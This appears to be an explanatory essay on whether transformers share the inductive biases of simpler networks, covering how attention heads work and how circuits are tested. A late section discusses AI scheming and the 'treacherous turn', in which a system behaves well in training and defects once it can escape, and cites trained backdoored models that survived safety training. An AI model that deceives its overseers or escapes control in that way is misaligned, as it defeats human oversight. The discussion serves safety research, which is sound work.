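# How the inductive biases of transformer language models compare with those of simpler networks, and what attention heads compute

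## Inductive bias, the architectures compared, and how an attention head works

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that use units called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Older language models included n-gram models, which counted word sequences, and recurrent networks, which processed a text one token at a time and kept a memory of fixed size.

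Much of what researchers know about how neural networks generalise comes from studying networks simpler than transformers, and they disagree about how much of it carries over. One question is whether a transformer tends to settle on the same kind of function as a simpler network trained on the same data. The answer depends partly on what attention heads compute, because the simpler networks lack attention. If heads mostly carry out computations that a recurrent network also learns, the older results should hold up reasonably well. But if heads make some functions easy that other designs learn only with difficulty, the older results are a poor guide wherever those functions matter.

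Some arguments in AI safety depend on how the inductive biases of transformers compare with those of simpler networks. AISafety.info, a site that introduces the field, describes one from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Many network architectures are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. Belrose and Pope have argued that a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly afterwards, is a high-frequency behaviour, which such networks would by default fail to learn. One commenter on the post found this too vague to be persuasive. The argument also assumes that a bias found in "many" networks holds for transformers in particular.

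Linguists have a version of the same dispute. Some critics argue that transformers cannot represent grammar because they learn from strings of words, as n-gram models did, and n-gram models could not tell an ungrammatical sentence from a merely rare one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, object to this argument, comparing it to concluding from the Wright brothers' flights that jets cannot cross the Atlantic.

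### What inductive bias means

A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others. AISafety.info gives the example of someone who logs how energetic they feel for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost line at each end. The estimates are decent between the logged points, but beyond them the line continues in one direction forever, even though energy goes up and down. More data does not fix this, because the method cannot produce a curve that repeats.

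Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples, a definition quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). Every learner needs one, as a small example from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows. A function that maps seven bits to one bit has 128 possible inputs. A training set that fixes the output for 64 of them leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit it perfectly. A learner that picks among those functions at random does no better than a coin toss on the other 64 inputs. To do better, a learner must favour some of the fitting functions over others.

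One way to write such a tendency down is as a prior over functions. Each setting of a network's weights θ makes the network compute some function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define the prior probability of a function f as the chance that randomly drawn weights produce it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

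Here M maps weights to functions, P_par is the distribution of the initial weights, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when θ yields f and 0 otherwise. If we repeatedly draw weights from P_par and keep only the draws that fit the training set, the remaining functions appear in proportion to P(f). If f turns up once in a thousand draws and g once in a million, the procedure returns f a thousand times as often, even though both fit the data equally well. Real networks aren't trained this way, so P(f) captures the whole bias only to the extent that real training resembles random draws. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) sets out this condition.

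A prior can rule a function out or make it unlikely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the first a restriction and the second a soft inductive bias, and illustrates both with polynomials. Allowing only a straight line is a restriction. The soft version allows powers up to, say, the fifteenth, but adds a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, where wⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th power. With γ = 2, a coefficient on the tenth power is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as an equal one on the constant term. The model therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty, and it fits a line to points that lie on a line. On Wilson's three test problems, the penalised fifteenth-order polynomial did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one at every data size.

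N-gram models have a hard inductive bias. A three-word model predicts each word from the two before it, so no amount of training text can make it use the third word back. Convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, are also restricted by design, in that they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Transformers have far less of this kind of restriction. Yet Wilson cites a 2023 result by Gruver and others that trained image transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when a picture is shifted, so a network's architecture is an unreliable guide to the function it learns.

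Rawski and Heinz, two of the commentators whom Futrell and Mahowald answer, doubt that the distinction makes sense, because every learner can represent only a fixed set of functions and so has a hard limit. Futrell and Mahowald accept that this limit exists but call it trivial, because in large networks the preferences within the set matter more than its boundary. A 2016 experiment by Zhang and others, which Mingard and colleagues describe, supports them. Networks reached zero training error on images with random labels, so they could represent useless functions, but networks of the same kind found functions that generalised when they were given the true labels.

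### Where the bias comes from

"The bias of transformers" is shorthand for the combined bias of the architecture and the training setup. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define inductive bias as everything other than the data that influences the solution. This includes the architecture (the fixed layout of the computation), the initial weights, and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights in training). *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also includes changes people make to the training data, such as adding shifted copies of each picture.

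*Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture, with random weights, is biased towards functions of a particular complexity, and that it generalises when the target function has that complexity too. Small changes to the architecture can shift this bias. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 models, changing only the transformer's nonlinearities, the simple curves that a network applies to single numbers between its matrix multiplications. Of two standard curves, GeLU did better on natural language and code, and ReLU did better on mathematics. Curves tuned for mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on language and code, even though a tuned pair takes only 128 numbers to describe. The models were small (40 to 120 million weights), and whether the effect holds in large ones is an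 open question.

Initial weights can provide some of the inductive bias that people attribute to architecture. Bencomo and colleagues compared MLPs (plain feed-forward networks), convolutional networks, LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and transformers, 430 models in all. They used meta-learning, which trains the starting weights over many related tasks so that the network learns a new task quickly. One task was to learn a concept such as "red and square" from five labelled objects. After 200 training steps from random starting weights, average accuracy ranged from 63.5% (MLPs given images) to 73.4% (LSTMs given bit strings). After a single step from meta-learned weights, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%, so most of the gap closed. A large gap remained on modular arithmetic. With 20 examples presented as images, LSTMs had a mean squared error of 0.12 and transformers 0.88, even on the moduli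 that the meta-training had covered. Most of the network designs had at most 64 units per layer, so these results are little evidence of how much starting weights matter in a language model.

Researchers disagree more about the optimiser's role. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network per experiment, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error) or one of its variants. They counted how often each labelling of the test set came up, and compared this with an estimate of how often it would come up if weights that fit the training data were drawn at random. The two agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, so they concluded that the prior P(f) is the main source of bias and the optimiser a secondary one. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter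 Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimiser matters more. They trained a small MLP on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, starting from the same weights with each optimiser. With Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact, the network forgot less of the earlier tasks and used fewer dimensions for its internal representation than with SGD or AdamW. An older study, *Identity Crisis* (2019), also found that convolutional networks with far more weights than their data could pin down gave very different outputs on test images depending on the optimiser.

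These results conflict less than they seem to. Mingard and colleagues counted labels on binary classification tasks, while Pascanu and colleagues studied forgetting and representations, using an optimiser that Mingard and colleagues had not tested. Neither experiment used a transformer.

The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. Futrell and Mahowald describe two studies that used the same dataset. In 2018, McCoy and others trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions and found that the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and others changed the training objective and obtained the rule based on sentence structure. Attributing a difference to architecture therefore requires holding everything else fixed, but many comparisons change several things at once.

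### Five ways to predict the next token

An n-gram model is a table of counts. To estimate the probability that "sat" follows "the cat", a three-word (trigram) model divides the number of times "the cat sat" occurs in its training text by the number of times "the cat" occurs. An n-gram model uses the exact last n−1 tokens and ignores everything earlier. Longer windows soon become impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token contexts, nearly all of which never appear in any training text. In the plain version, counts for "the cat sat" also don't improve predictions about "the dog sat".

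The neural models avoid that last problem by starting from embeddings, learned lists of numbers that can be similar for similar tokens. At the output, they turn a final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities. The architectures differ in how they compute that final vector from the embeddings.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) used as a language model concatenates the embeddings of a fixed number of preceding tokens into one vector and passes it through alternating matrix multiplications and nonlinearities. Given enough units, it can approximate any function of that window. Bencomo and colleagues point out that it assumes nothing about the input beyond its size. However, each position in the window has its own weights, so a regularity learned for the third token back does not carry over to the fourth. Text outside the window has no effect on the output.

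An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is the best-known recurrent network. It reads the tokens in order and updates a state, a fixed number of stored values. Reading in sequence builds token order into the architecture. At each token, the LSTM computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep, how much new material to add and how much to pass on to the prediction. The state doesn't grow with the text, so anything the LSTM retains from the beginning has to survive every later update. Training is slow on long texts because each step needs the result of the step before.

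State space models (SSMs) are a modern recurrent design that removes this bottleneck in training. With u for the input and s for the state, the recurrence given in *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) is

$$s_t = A(u_t)\,s_{t-1} + B(u_t)\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C(u_t)\,s_t + D\,u_t$$

In a state-space model, the old state affects the new one only through multiplication by a matrix. Because there is no nonlinearity between one state and the next, the hardware can process a whole training text in parallel. S4, an early version, used the same matrices at every step. Mamba computes them from the current input, so one token can erase part of the state and another can leave it unchanged (*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, 2026). The state still has a fixed size, and *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) points out that this saves space but loses information, since everything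 past has to fit into it.

Each attention head in a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token so far, rather than compressing the text into a fixed-size state. It compares each new token with all the stored keys, so it can use any token in its context directly, however far back. Storage and the work per token therefore grow with the length of the text. The MLP blocks between attention layers each act on one position at a time. Without attention, no information would move between positions, and the model would predict from the current token alone (plus its position number), much like an n-gram model with n = 2.

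Some models now combine these architectures. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes hybrid models as interleaving many fixed-state layers with a smaller number of attention layers. People also make hybrids by converting some layers of a finished transformer.

### One attention head, step by step

At each position i, the head starts from a vector xᵢ, which holds what the network has computed for that position so far. Three learned matrices turn it into three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The matrices are trained only to reduce prediction error, but the query is often loosely described as what to look for, the key as what queries are matched against, and the value as the information passed on.

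The head then takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and divides by the square root of the head dimension d, the length of those vectors. (Later positions stay out, because they contain the answer.) The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, brings the average back to full length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write this for a whole text at once. For a single position it comes to

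$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose the text is "Maria sang beautifully", the head is at the third word, and d = 4. If the dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0, dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67 on "Maria", 0.24 on "sang" and 0.09 on "beautifully". If the first entries of the three value vectors are 1, 0 and 1, the first entry of the weighted average is 0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76.

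Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 moves the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a head with large enough scores puts nearly all its weight on one position. Each weight also depends on the other words' scores. Adding a fourth word with a score of 2 lowers the weight on "Maria" from 0.67 to 0.40, even though its own score is unchanged. The formula doesn't include word order, so shuffling the earlier vectors leaves the output the same. This is why a transformer needs explicit information about position.

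Without the softmax, the head's output (before W_O) would be Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ, which equals (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qᵢ. The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it, so the head no longer needs the individual keys and values and becomes a recurrent network. This is linear attention. In the framework of *Priming* (2026), it is the special case of a state space model in which the old state passes on unchanged and the key serves as B. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the size of the state for a normalised version as d² + d numbers, which is 4,160 for d = 64, whatever the length of the text. A softmax head of the same dimension stores 128 numbers per token, or 128,000 after 1,000 tokens.

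### What a head reads, what it writes, and the residual stream

The four matrices in the formula affect a head's output only through two products. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ, and the output is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(W_O W_V)xⱼ. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits a head into a query-key (QK) part, which determines the positions it reads from, and an output-value (OV) part, which determines what it writes given the attention weights. If each vector xᵢ has 768 numbers and the head dimension is 64, each product is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, so a head can match on, and move, only a small part of the information at each position.

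*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) expresses both parts of a first-layer head, the QK and OV products, directly in terms of tokens. Putting the embedding matrix on either side of the QK product gives a table of the scores (before scaling) between every pair of tokens. Putting the embedding matrix before the OV product and the final output matrix after it gives a table of how attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. If the diagonal entries of the second table are large, the head copies tokens, so attending to "Maria" makes "Maria" more likely to come next. In later layers the tables are less informative because the vectors there are no longer plain embeddings.

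What they are instead is a running sum. Each position has its own residual stream, a vector that begins as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. After layer ℓ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where Attnₖ is itself the sum of that layer's heads. Nothing passes between the streams of different positions except through attention. And because the contributions add up, a researcher can take the final vector apart and ask how much each head and each MLP block put towards a given next token. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component. Barez and colleagues justify the omission on the grounds that, for a fixed input, most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices and the remainder is a single scaling factor.

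The sum also lets heads in different layers work together. One head can add information to the stream at a position, and a head in a later layer can use it as part of a query, a key or a value.

### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are heads, MLP blocks or smaller units, and whose edges are the routes by which information passes between them. Their first example is a pair of heads that supports in-context learning. One of the pair is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In-context learning means getting better at a task by using material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a model might see three English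 words with their French translations and then correctly translate a fourth.

Attention weights are easy to plot, but Jain and Wallace, and then Wiegreffe and Pinter, argued in 2019 over whether they can be treated as an explanation. The formula for a head's output gives reason for caution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes that output as a sum of terms aᵢⱼxⱼW_OV. A term can be close to zero even when the weight aᵢⱼ is close to one, if the OV part maps that position's vector to almost nothing. The weights must also sum to one, so a head puts weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information. In later layers, the stream at the position of "sang" may also hold information about "Maria", so a plot that shows attention to "sang" does not reveal which of the two the head picked up. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the OV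 part as the opaque half of the head for much the same reason, since people can inspect the attention map but could not be expected to name the coordinates of the vector that the head moves.

Researchers test a head's causal effect by intervening on it. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts, then measures how much worse the model performs. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, since the rest of the network may never have received an output of zero in training. A drop in performance shows that the model relied on the component in some way, but not what the component contributed.

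Activation patching is a more specific test that uses a pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and records one head's output, then runs it on the second with the recorded output in place of the head's own. If the probability of "Paris" rises, that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the rest of the model uses. If the model's predictions don't change, the head does not matter for this contrast on its own, even if its attention pattern looks striking. It may still matter for another contrast or in combination with other heads.

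## The main views and where they disagree

Transformers could not generalise without an inductive bias, but researchers disagree about whether it is the same bias that earlier work found in MLPs, convolutional networks and LSTMs. Some think it is essentially the same. Others think attention changes it enough to make the older results misleading. Still others think an architecture's "bias" covers too many things for a single comparison. Researchers also disagree about whether an attention head is a natural part of the model with its own function or just a convenient place to divide it.

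### The case for a shared bias

The case for a shared bias draws on work by Mingard, Teney, Goldblum and their co-authors. Its starting point is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, because a simple function constrains few of the weights and leaves the others free to vary. Short computer programs have a similar advantage. Suppose someone fills a 100-bit tape at random, and a machine runs whatever program is at the start of the tape and ignores the rest. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ different tapes run it. A 50-bit program leaves 50 bits free, so only 2⁵⁰ tapes run it. The shorter program comes up about a billion times as often, even though nobody built in a preference for short programs.

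A neural network is not a machine of that kind, so the analogy needs support from measurements. *Neural Redshift* provides some by showing that common components such as ReLU bias untrained networks toward low complexity.

The remaining premise is that a transformer contains little that would undo this preference for simple functions. In the standard design, with vectors of length d, the attention part of a layer has four d × d matrices, and the MLP block has two matrices of size d × 4d. About two thirds of the layer's weights are therefore in an ordinary MLP. Transformers also start from random weights and are trained with the same family of optimisers as simpler networks. If the preference comes from these ingredients, transformers should have it too. Mingard and colleagues got similar results for fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks, which have very different layouts, so the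 preference probably doesn't depend on any one layout.

The weak point is the assumption that attention adds nothing important. An attention head multiplies together quantities it has computed from the input, which a plain MLP layer does not do. Teney and colleagues found that swapping one nonlinearity for another can change which tasks a transformer learns well, so adding attention might change a good deal more. A shared preference for simplicity is also weak evidence that two architectures have similar biases. Anything that generalises from real data has to favour simplicity of some kind, so they could share that much and still differ in ways that matter.

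### The case that attention changes the bias

People who expect transformers to have a different inductive bias from simpler networks can accept that every architecture is biased toward simple functions, but they argue that which functions are simple depends on the architecture. A function that takes few weights to express in one architecture may take many in another, so two networks that are both biased toward simplicity can fit the same data with different functions.

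A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around*, a post about why inductive bias still matters in large models, compared how three architectures would implement a loop. A plain MLP uses each weight once per input, so repeating a step ten times takes ten copies of the step, each with its own weights. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, which is a kind of loop, but the repetitions run in parallel and none takes another's result as input. Ten steps in sequence therefore need different weights for each step. A recurrent network applies the same weights to its previous state, so it needs only one copy of the step.

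The commenter also argued that a procedure that uses the same step in several places is harder to find through training, as well as longer to write down. Gradient descent adjusts each weight without regard to how the others are changing, so an MLP or a transformer has to learn that step independently in each place.

By this reasoning, a recurrent network should more readily learn to keep a running total modulo 5, because it can learn one update rule and reuse it. A transformer should more readily learn to look up a single item from far back in a text, because it still stores that item's key and value. An experiment on LSTMs would then be a poor guide to transformers whenever the training data fits both kinds of function.

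But the argument about loops applies only to a single pass through the network. A language model that generates text adds each new token to its input and runs again, so it can work through a sequence of steps by writing them down. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer rely on this. What one pass can do easily still affects what such a model learns, but it no longer limits the whole computation.

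Someone could still expect these differences to fade as models grow, because in Bayesian statistics enough data overwhelms any prior that does not rule out the truth. *Inductive biases stick around* argues against applying this to deep learning, citing double descent, in which test error falls as models get larger, rises around the size at which they can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. Past that size every model fits the training data perfectly, so a larger model's lower test error must come from its inductive bias.

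Commenters objected that double descent appears only when people keep training long after performance on held-out data has stopped improving, which practitioners usually avoid. They also objected that for a model of fixed size, more data does reduce the influence of the inductive bias. Large language models don't fit their training text perfectly, so the argument from double descent doesn't apply to them directly.

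### Why bias may not be a single quantity

People often rank architectures by how much inductive bias they have, with convolutional networks at the top, then transformers, then MLPs. In a 2020 exchange, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to this ranking. His correspondent had described the move from convolutional networks to transformers as a removal of bias, and predicted that models without attention would catch up within three years.

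Nostalgebraist pointed out that a convolutional network differs from an MLP in two separate ways. It uses the same weights at every position, and each unit looks only at nearby positions. A designer can have either property without the other:

| | Separate weights for each position | Same weights at every position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can use any position in its input** | MLP | Transformer |
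| **Uses nearby positions only** | Locally connected network | Convolutional network |

A convolutional network shares weights between positions and connects only nearby positions. Transformers drop the restriction to nearby positions and locally connected networks drop the weight sharing, but nostalgebraist expected only the transformer to do well on text. Weight sharing suits text because a phrase usually means the same thing wherever it appears, but a restriction to nearby positions is a bad fit because a word can depend on another word many sentences earlier.

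Counting weights doesn't produce a sensible ranking either. For an input of 1,000 positions with one number at each, a plain MLP layer with 1,000 outputs has a million weights. A layer that looks at three neighbouring positions has about 3,000 weights if each position has its own, and three if all positions share them, as in a convolutional layer. An attention head has four, one for each of its matrices, so this count places it next to the convolutional layer even though it can draw on all 1,000 positions.

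Nostalgebraist concluded that how well an architecture suits a domain depends on both its biases and the domain. Teney and colleagues' later results on nonlinearities suggest the same. On this view, we can only say whether transformers have the same bias as simpler networks for a specific property and task.

This position is the hardest of the three to refute, partly because it makes the fewest predictions. It is compatible with much of the case for a shared bias, because a preference for low complexity could be one of the properties that most architectures have in common. But if it is correct, we can't conclude that networks will generalise alike just because they share one bias.

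### Whether an attention head is a natural unit

The view that some heads are functional units goes back to Elhage and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Catherine Olsson, Kevin Wang and their co-authors developed it further. It rests on the fact that each head has its own QK and OV parts, sets its attention weights independently of the other heads in its layer, and adds its output to the residual stream as a separate term. Training can therefore give a single head a self-contained function.

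Researchers have about as much reason to name an attention head as a programmer has to name a subroutine if the head attends according to a rule a person can state, its OV circuit writes what the rule calls for, and removing the head damages the behaviour in question. The induction head is the standard example. Some heads fit this description, but it is unclear how many.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and they call it naive to split them that way. Early researchers studied neurons one at a time, following an old neuroscience doctrine that the single neuron is the functional unit of the nervous system, but found that many neurons respond to several kinds of thing. Heads do this too, and a model may also spread one piece of information over several heads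 or layers. If heads and jobs do not match one to one, explaining a model head by head will miss how it works.

The formula for a head's output shows how a boundary between heads can be arbitrary. Suppose two heads in the same layer always produce the same attention weights aᵢⱼ, and write M₁ and M₂ for their OV matrices. Together they contribute

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(M_1 + M_2)\,x_j$$

If two heads attend to the same positions with the same weights, only the sum M₁ + M₂ affects the model, where M₁ and M₂ are the matrices that map what each head reads to what it writes. Adding a matrix R to M₁ and subtracting it from M₂ changes what each head writes but not the model's behaviour, as long as the new matrices stay within the rank that a head allows. Describing what either head writes by itself would then be pointless. If the two heads attend to different positions, this freedom mostly disappears,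 and it makes sense to describe them separately. So whether a single head is a meaningful unit may vary from head to head.

The two sides overlap, since Neel Nanda is an author of both the *Framework* and the *Open Problems* review, though the review cautions that it doesn't necessarily represent each author's opinion. Researchers also haven't agreed on a replacement for heads. The most popular alternative is sparse dictionary learning, which looks for directions in a network's internal vectors that are active only occasionally. Sharkey and colleagues say it's not obvious how to apply this to information spread across heads, and they consider how to divide up a network an open problem.

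If a few attention heads carry out algorithms that depend on attention, they could explain why transformers learn some functions easily. But if a recurrent network trained on the same text learns the same algorithm by other means, the data probably matters more than the architecture. If the computation is instead spread over many components, researchers need a way to compare the networks' algorithms without matching individual components.

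### A safety argument that depends on the comparison

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses inductive bias to argue that AI systems are unlikely to scheme, meaning to behave well in training while planning to pursue other aims later. It responds to a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. One argument in that report is that there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that training could produce, because a schemer could do well in training with almost any ultimate goal, while a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific one.

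Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to other problems, but the network still generalised. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, answered that the proper thing to count is programs or weight settings, as with the 100-bit tape, and that such a count does predict generalisation. In either case, we can learn little from the number of possible functions until we know which of them training favours.

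Belrose and Pope think that what training favours counts against scheming. One of their reasons goes as follows:

- Neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change.
- A treacherous turn requires a dramatic change in behaviour in response to subtle cues that the system is outside a test and could escape.
- Training is therefore unlikely to produce a treacherous turn by default.

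They present this in two sentences, among several points made "very briefly". In the discussion that followed, Belrose cited the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of randomly initialised networks, which favours lower frequencies under weak assumptions. She also said that the claim is about what networks tend to learn, since a wide enough network can learn any continuous function, and that training data full of people scheming against one another could override the tendency.

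There is good evidence for the first premise in simpler networks. Fourier analysis of deep ReLU networks shows that they can't easily fluctuate in one small region without changing their behaviour elsewhere. This evidence carries over to transformers if they share the bias of simpler networks, but if attention changes the bias, researchers have to test the premise in transformers directly. The bias also depends on a network's components. Standard small networks trained to store a picture by mapping coordinates to pixel colours struggle with sharp detail, and a different nonlinearity can fix this.

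The second premise is more doubtful. In a discussion of AISafety.info's summary of the argument, one participant said that frequency is a low-level concept, and that it isn't obvious how to build high-level concepts from low-frequency pieces and then judge whether the result is low-frequency. The participant thought opposing claims, such as that maximising a utility function has a "low description length", were about as hand-wavy.

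No one can yet test the claim that a treacherous turn is high-frequency, because frequency has no meaning without a measure of distance between inputs, and Belrose and Pope don't say which measure they have in mind. For the network that stores a picture, two inputs are close if they are neighbouring points. For a language model, it's unclear what "close" should mean. "Do open the file" and "Do not open the file" differ by one word, but a useful model has to treat them very differently. Conversely, a prompt from a test and a prompt from real use might look alike to a person yet produce very different vectors inside the model, so acting differently on them could be a smooth function of those vectors.

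Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out a further problem, which is that smooth functions and functions with short descriptions are different things. A tall square wave has a short description but jumps abruptly, while a gentle curve through a thousand random heights is smooth but takes a thousand numbers to write down. "Cooperate until you can escape, then stop" looks more like the square wave, so a bias towards smoothness would count against it, while a bias towards short descriptions might favour it. The argument therefore depends on which kind of simplicity transformers are biased towards.

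The argument may also count against useful systems. Max H, a commenter on the essay, said that a strong bias against scheming would imply some bias against usefulness, because both draw on the same general abilities. Useful systems have to change their behaviour sharply in response to small cues, such as one wrong character in a line of code. Belrose called Max H's argument an equivocation, saying that people could train an AI to run a scam, but that this is no reason to expect AIs to scheme against them spontaneously. Earlier in the exchange, she had said that a model will scheme in a given context only if its training data makes scheming likely in that context. That may be right, but it depends on the training data, not on a preference for low frequencies.

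Hubinger's team had already trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared, and found that the behaviour survived later safety training. So transformers can learn a function of this kind. But a critic in the same discussion noted that the team had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result is little help in judging whether it would arise by itself. The low-frequency argument is at most weak evidence about transformers. Strengthening it would require defining frequency for text, measuring it in transformers, and showing that a treacherous turn has a higher frequency than the abrupt changes that language models routinely learn.

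### Questions that evidence could answer

Most of these disagreements come down to questions that experiments can address:

- When transformers and simpler networks train on the same incomplete data, do they fill in the missing cases with the same simple functions, by the same measure of simplicity?
- Does attention make recall easier to learn, and does recurrence make it easier to keep track of a changing state, when model size and training are equal?
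- Do different architectures trained on the same text make different predictions, and does the gap shrink or grow with scale?
- How much in-context learning does a transformer lose when researchers remove its induction heads?
- Can researchers give other heads a stated algorithm that correctly predicts what the model does on new inputs?
- Does removing a single head disable one identifiable computation, or does it affect many at once while other heads make up for the loss?
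- Do recurrent and state space models learn the same algorithms as attention heads, or do they solve the same tasks in another way?

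## Whether transformers and simpler networks prefer the same simple functions

To tell whether two architectures prefer the same simple functions, researchers need a measure of simplicity that applies to both. Those who compare transformers with simpler networks often use sensitivity, the chance that flipping one randomly chosen input bit changes a function's output. They can estimate it for any architecture by running the network on pairs of inputs that differ in one bit.

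### Sensitivity, frequency and description length

For a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer to a string of n bits, sensitivity is

$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right]$$

where x is a random string, i is a random position, and x^⊕i is x with its i-th bit flipped. On three bits there are eight strings and three positions, which makes 24 possible flips. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) changes with every flip, so its sensitivity is 1. A function that copies the first bit changes only when the flip hits that bit, which is 8 flips out of 24, or 1/3. Majority never changes when the string is 000 or 111. From each of the other six strings, two of the three flips change it. Starting from 110, for example, flipping either of the ones leaves a single one. That makes 12 flips out of 24, or 1/2.

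Three bits are too few to tell majority apart from a function with random answers, which also has a sensitivity of 1/2 on average. Longer strings separate them:

| Function | 3 bits | 41 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
| Random answers (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Copy the first bit | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Low sensitivity is the same thing as low frequency, for a suitable definition of frequency. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones, and a parity over many bits corresponds to a high tone. If f takes the values +1 and −1, and w_A is the weight on the parity over subset A, then the squared weights sum to one and

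$$\mathcal{S}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} |A|\, w_A^2$$

With bits written as +1 and −1, three-bit majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Each of the four squared weights is 1/4, and the subsets have sizes 1, 1, 1 and 3. Multiplying each squared weight by its subset's size and adding the results gives 6/4. Dividing by the number of bits, three, gives 1/2 again.

Low sensitivity also implies a short description. Suppose that no string has more than k bits whose flip would change the answer. Then the function's values on strings with at most 2k ones determine its value everywhere, a result that Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, use to bound a learner's error. For 40 bits and k = 1, 821 values settle the other trillion or so. The reverse doesn't hold, since parity takes one line to describe and has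 the highest sensitivity possible. A learner biased towards short descriptions should find parity attractive, while a learner biased towards low sensitivity should avoid it. (The safety argument from low frequency depends on the same distinction.)

### What networks with random weights compute

The case for a shared bias requires the prior from random weights, P(f), to favour simple functions, and trained networks to learn functions in roughly the proportions that this prior predicts.

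*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests the first condition on fully connected networks with seven-bit inputs. The paper represents each function as the string of its 128 outputs and measures its complexity K by how well that string compresses. With ordinary initial weights, the probability P(f) that a random network computes the function f fell roughly as 2^−K. Since the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity, whereas a function picked uniformly at random is almost never simple.

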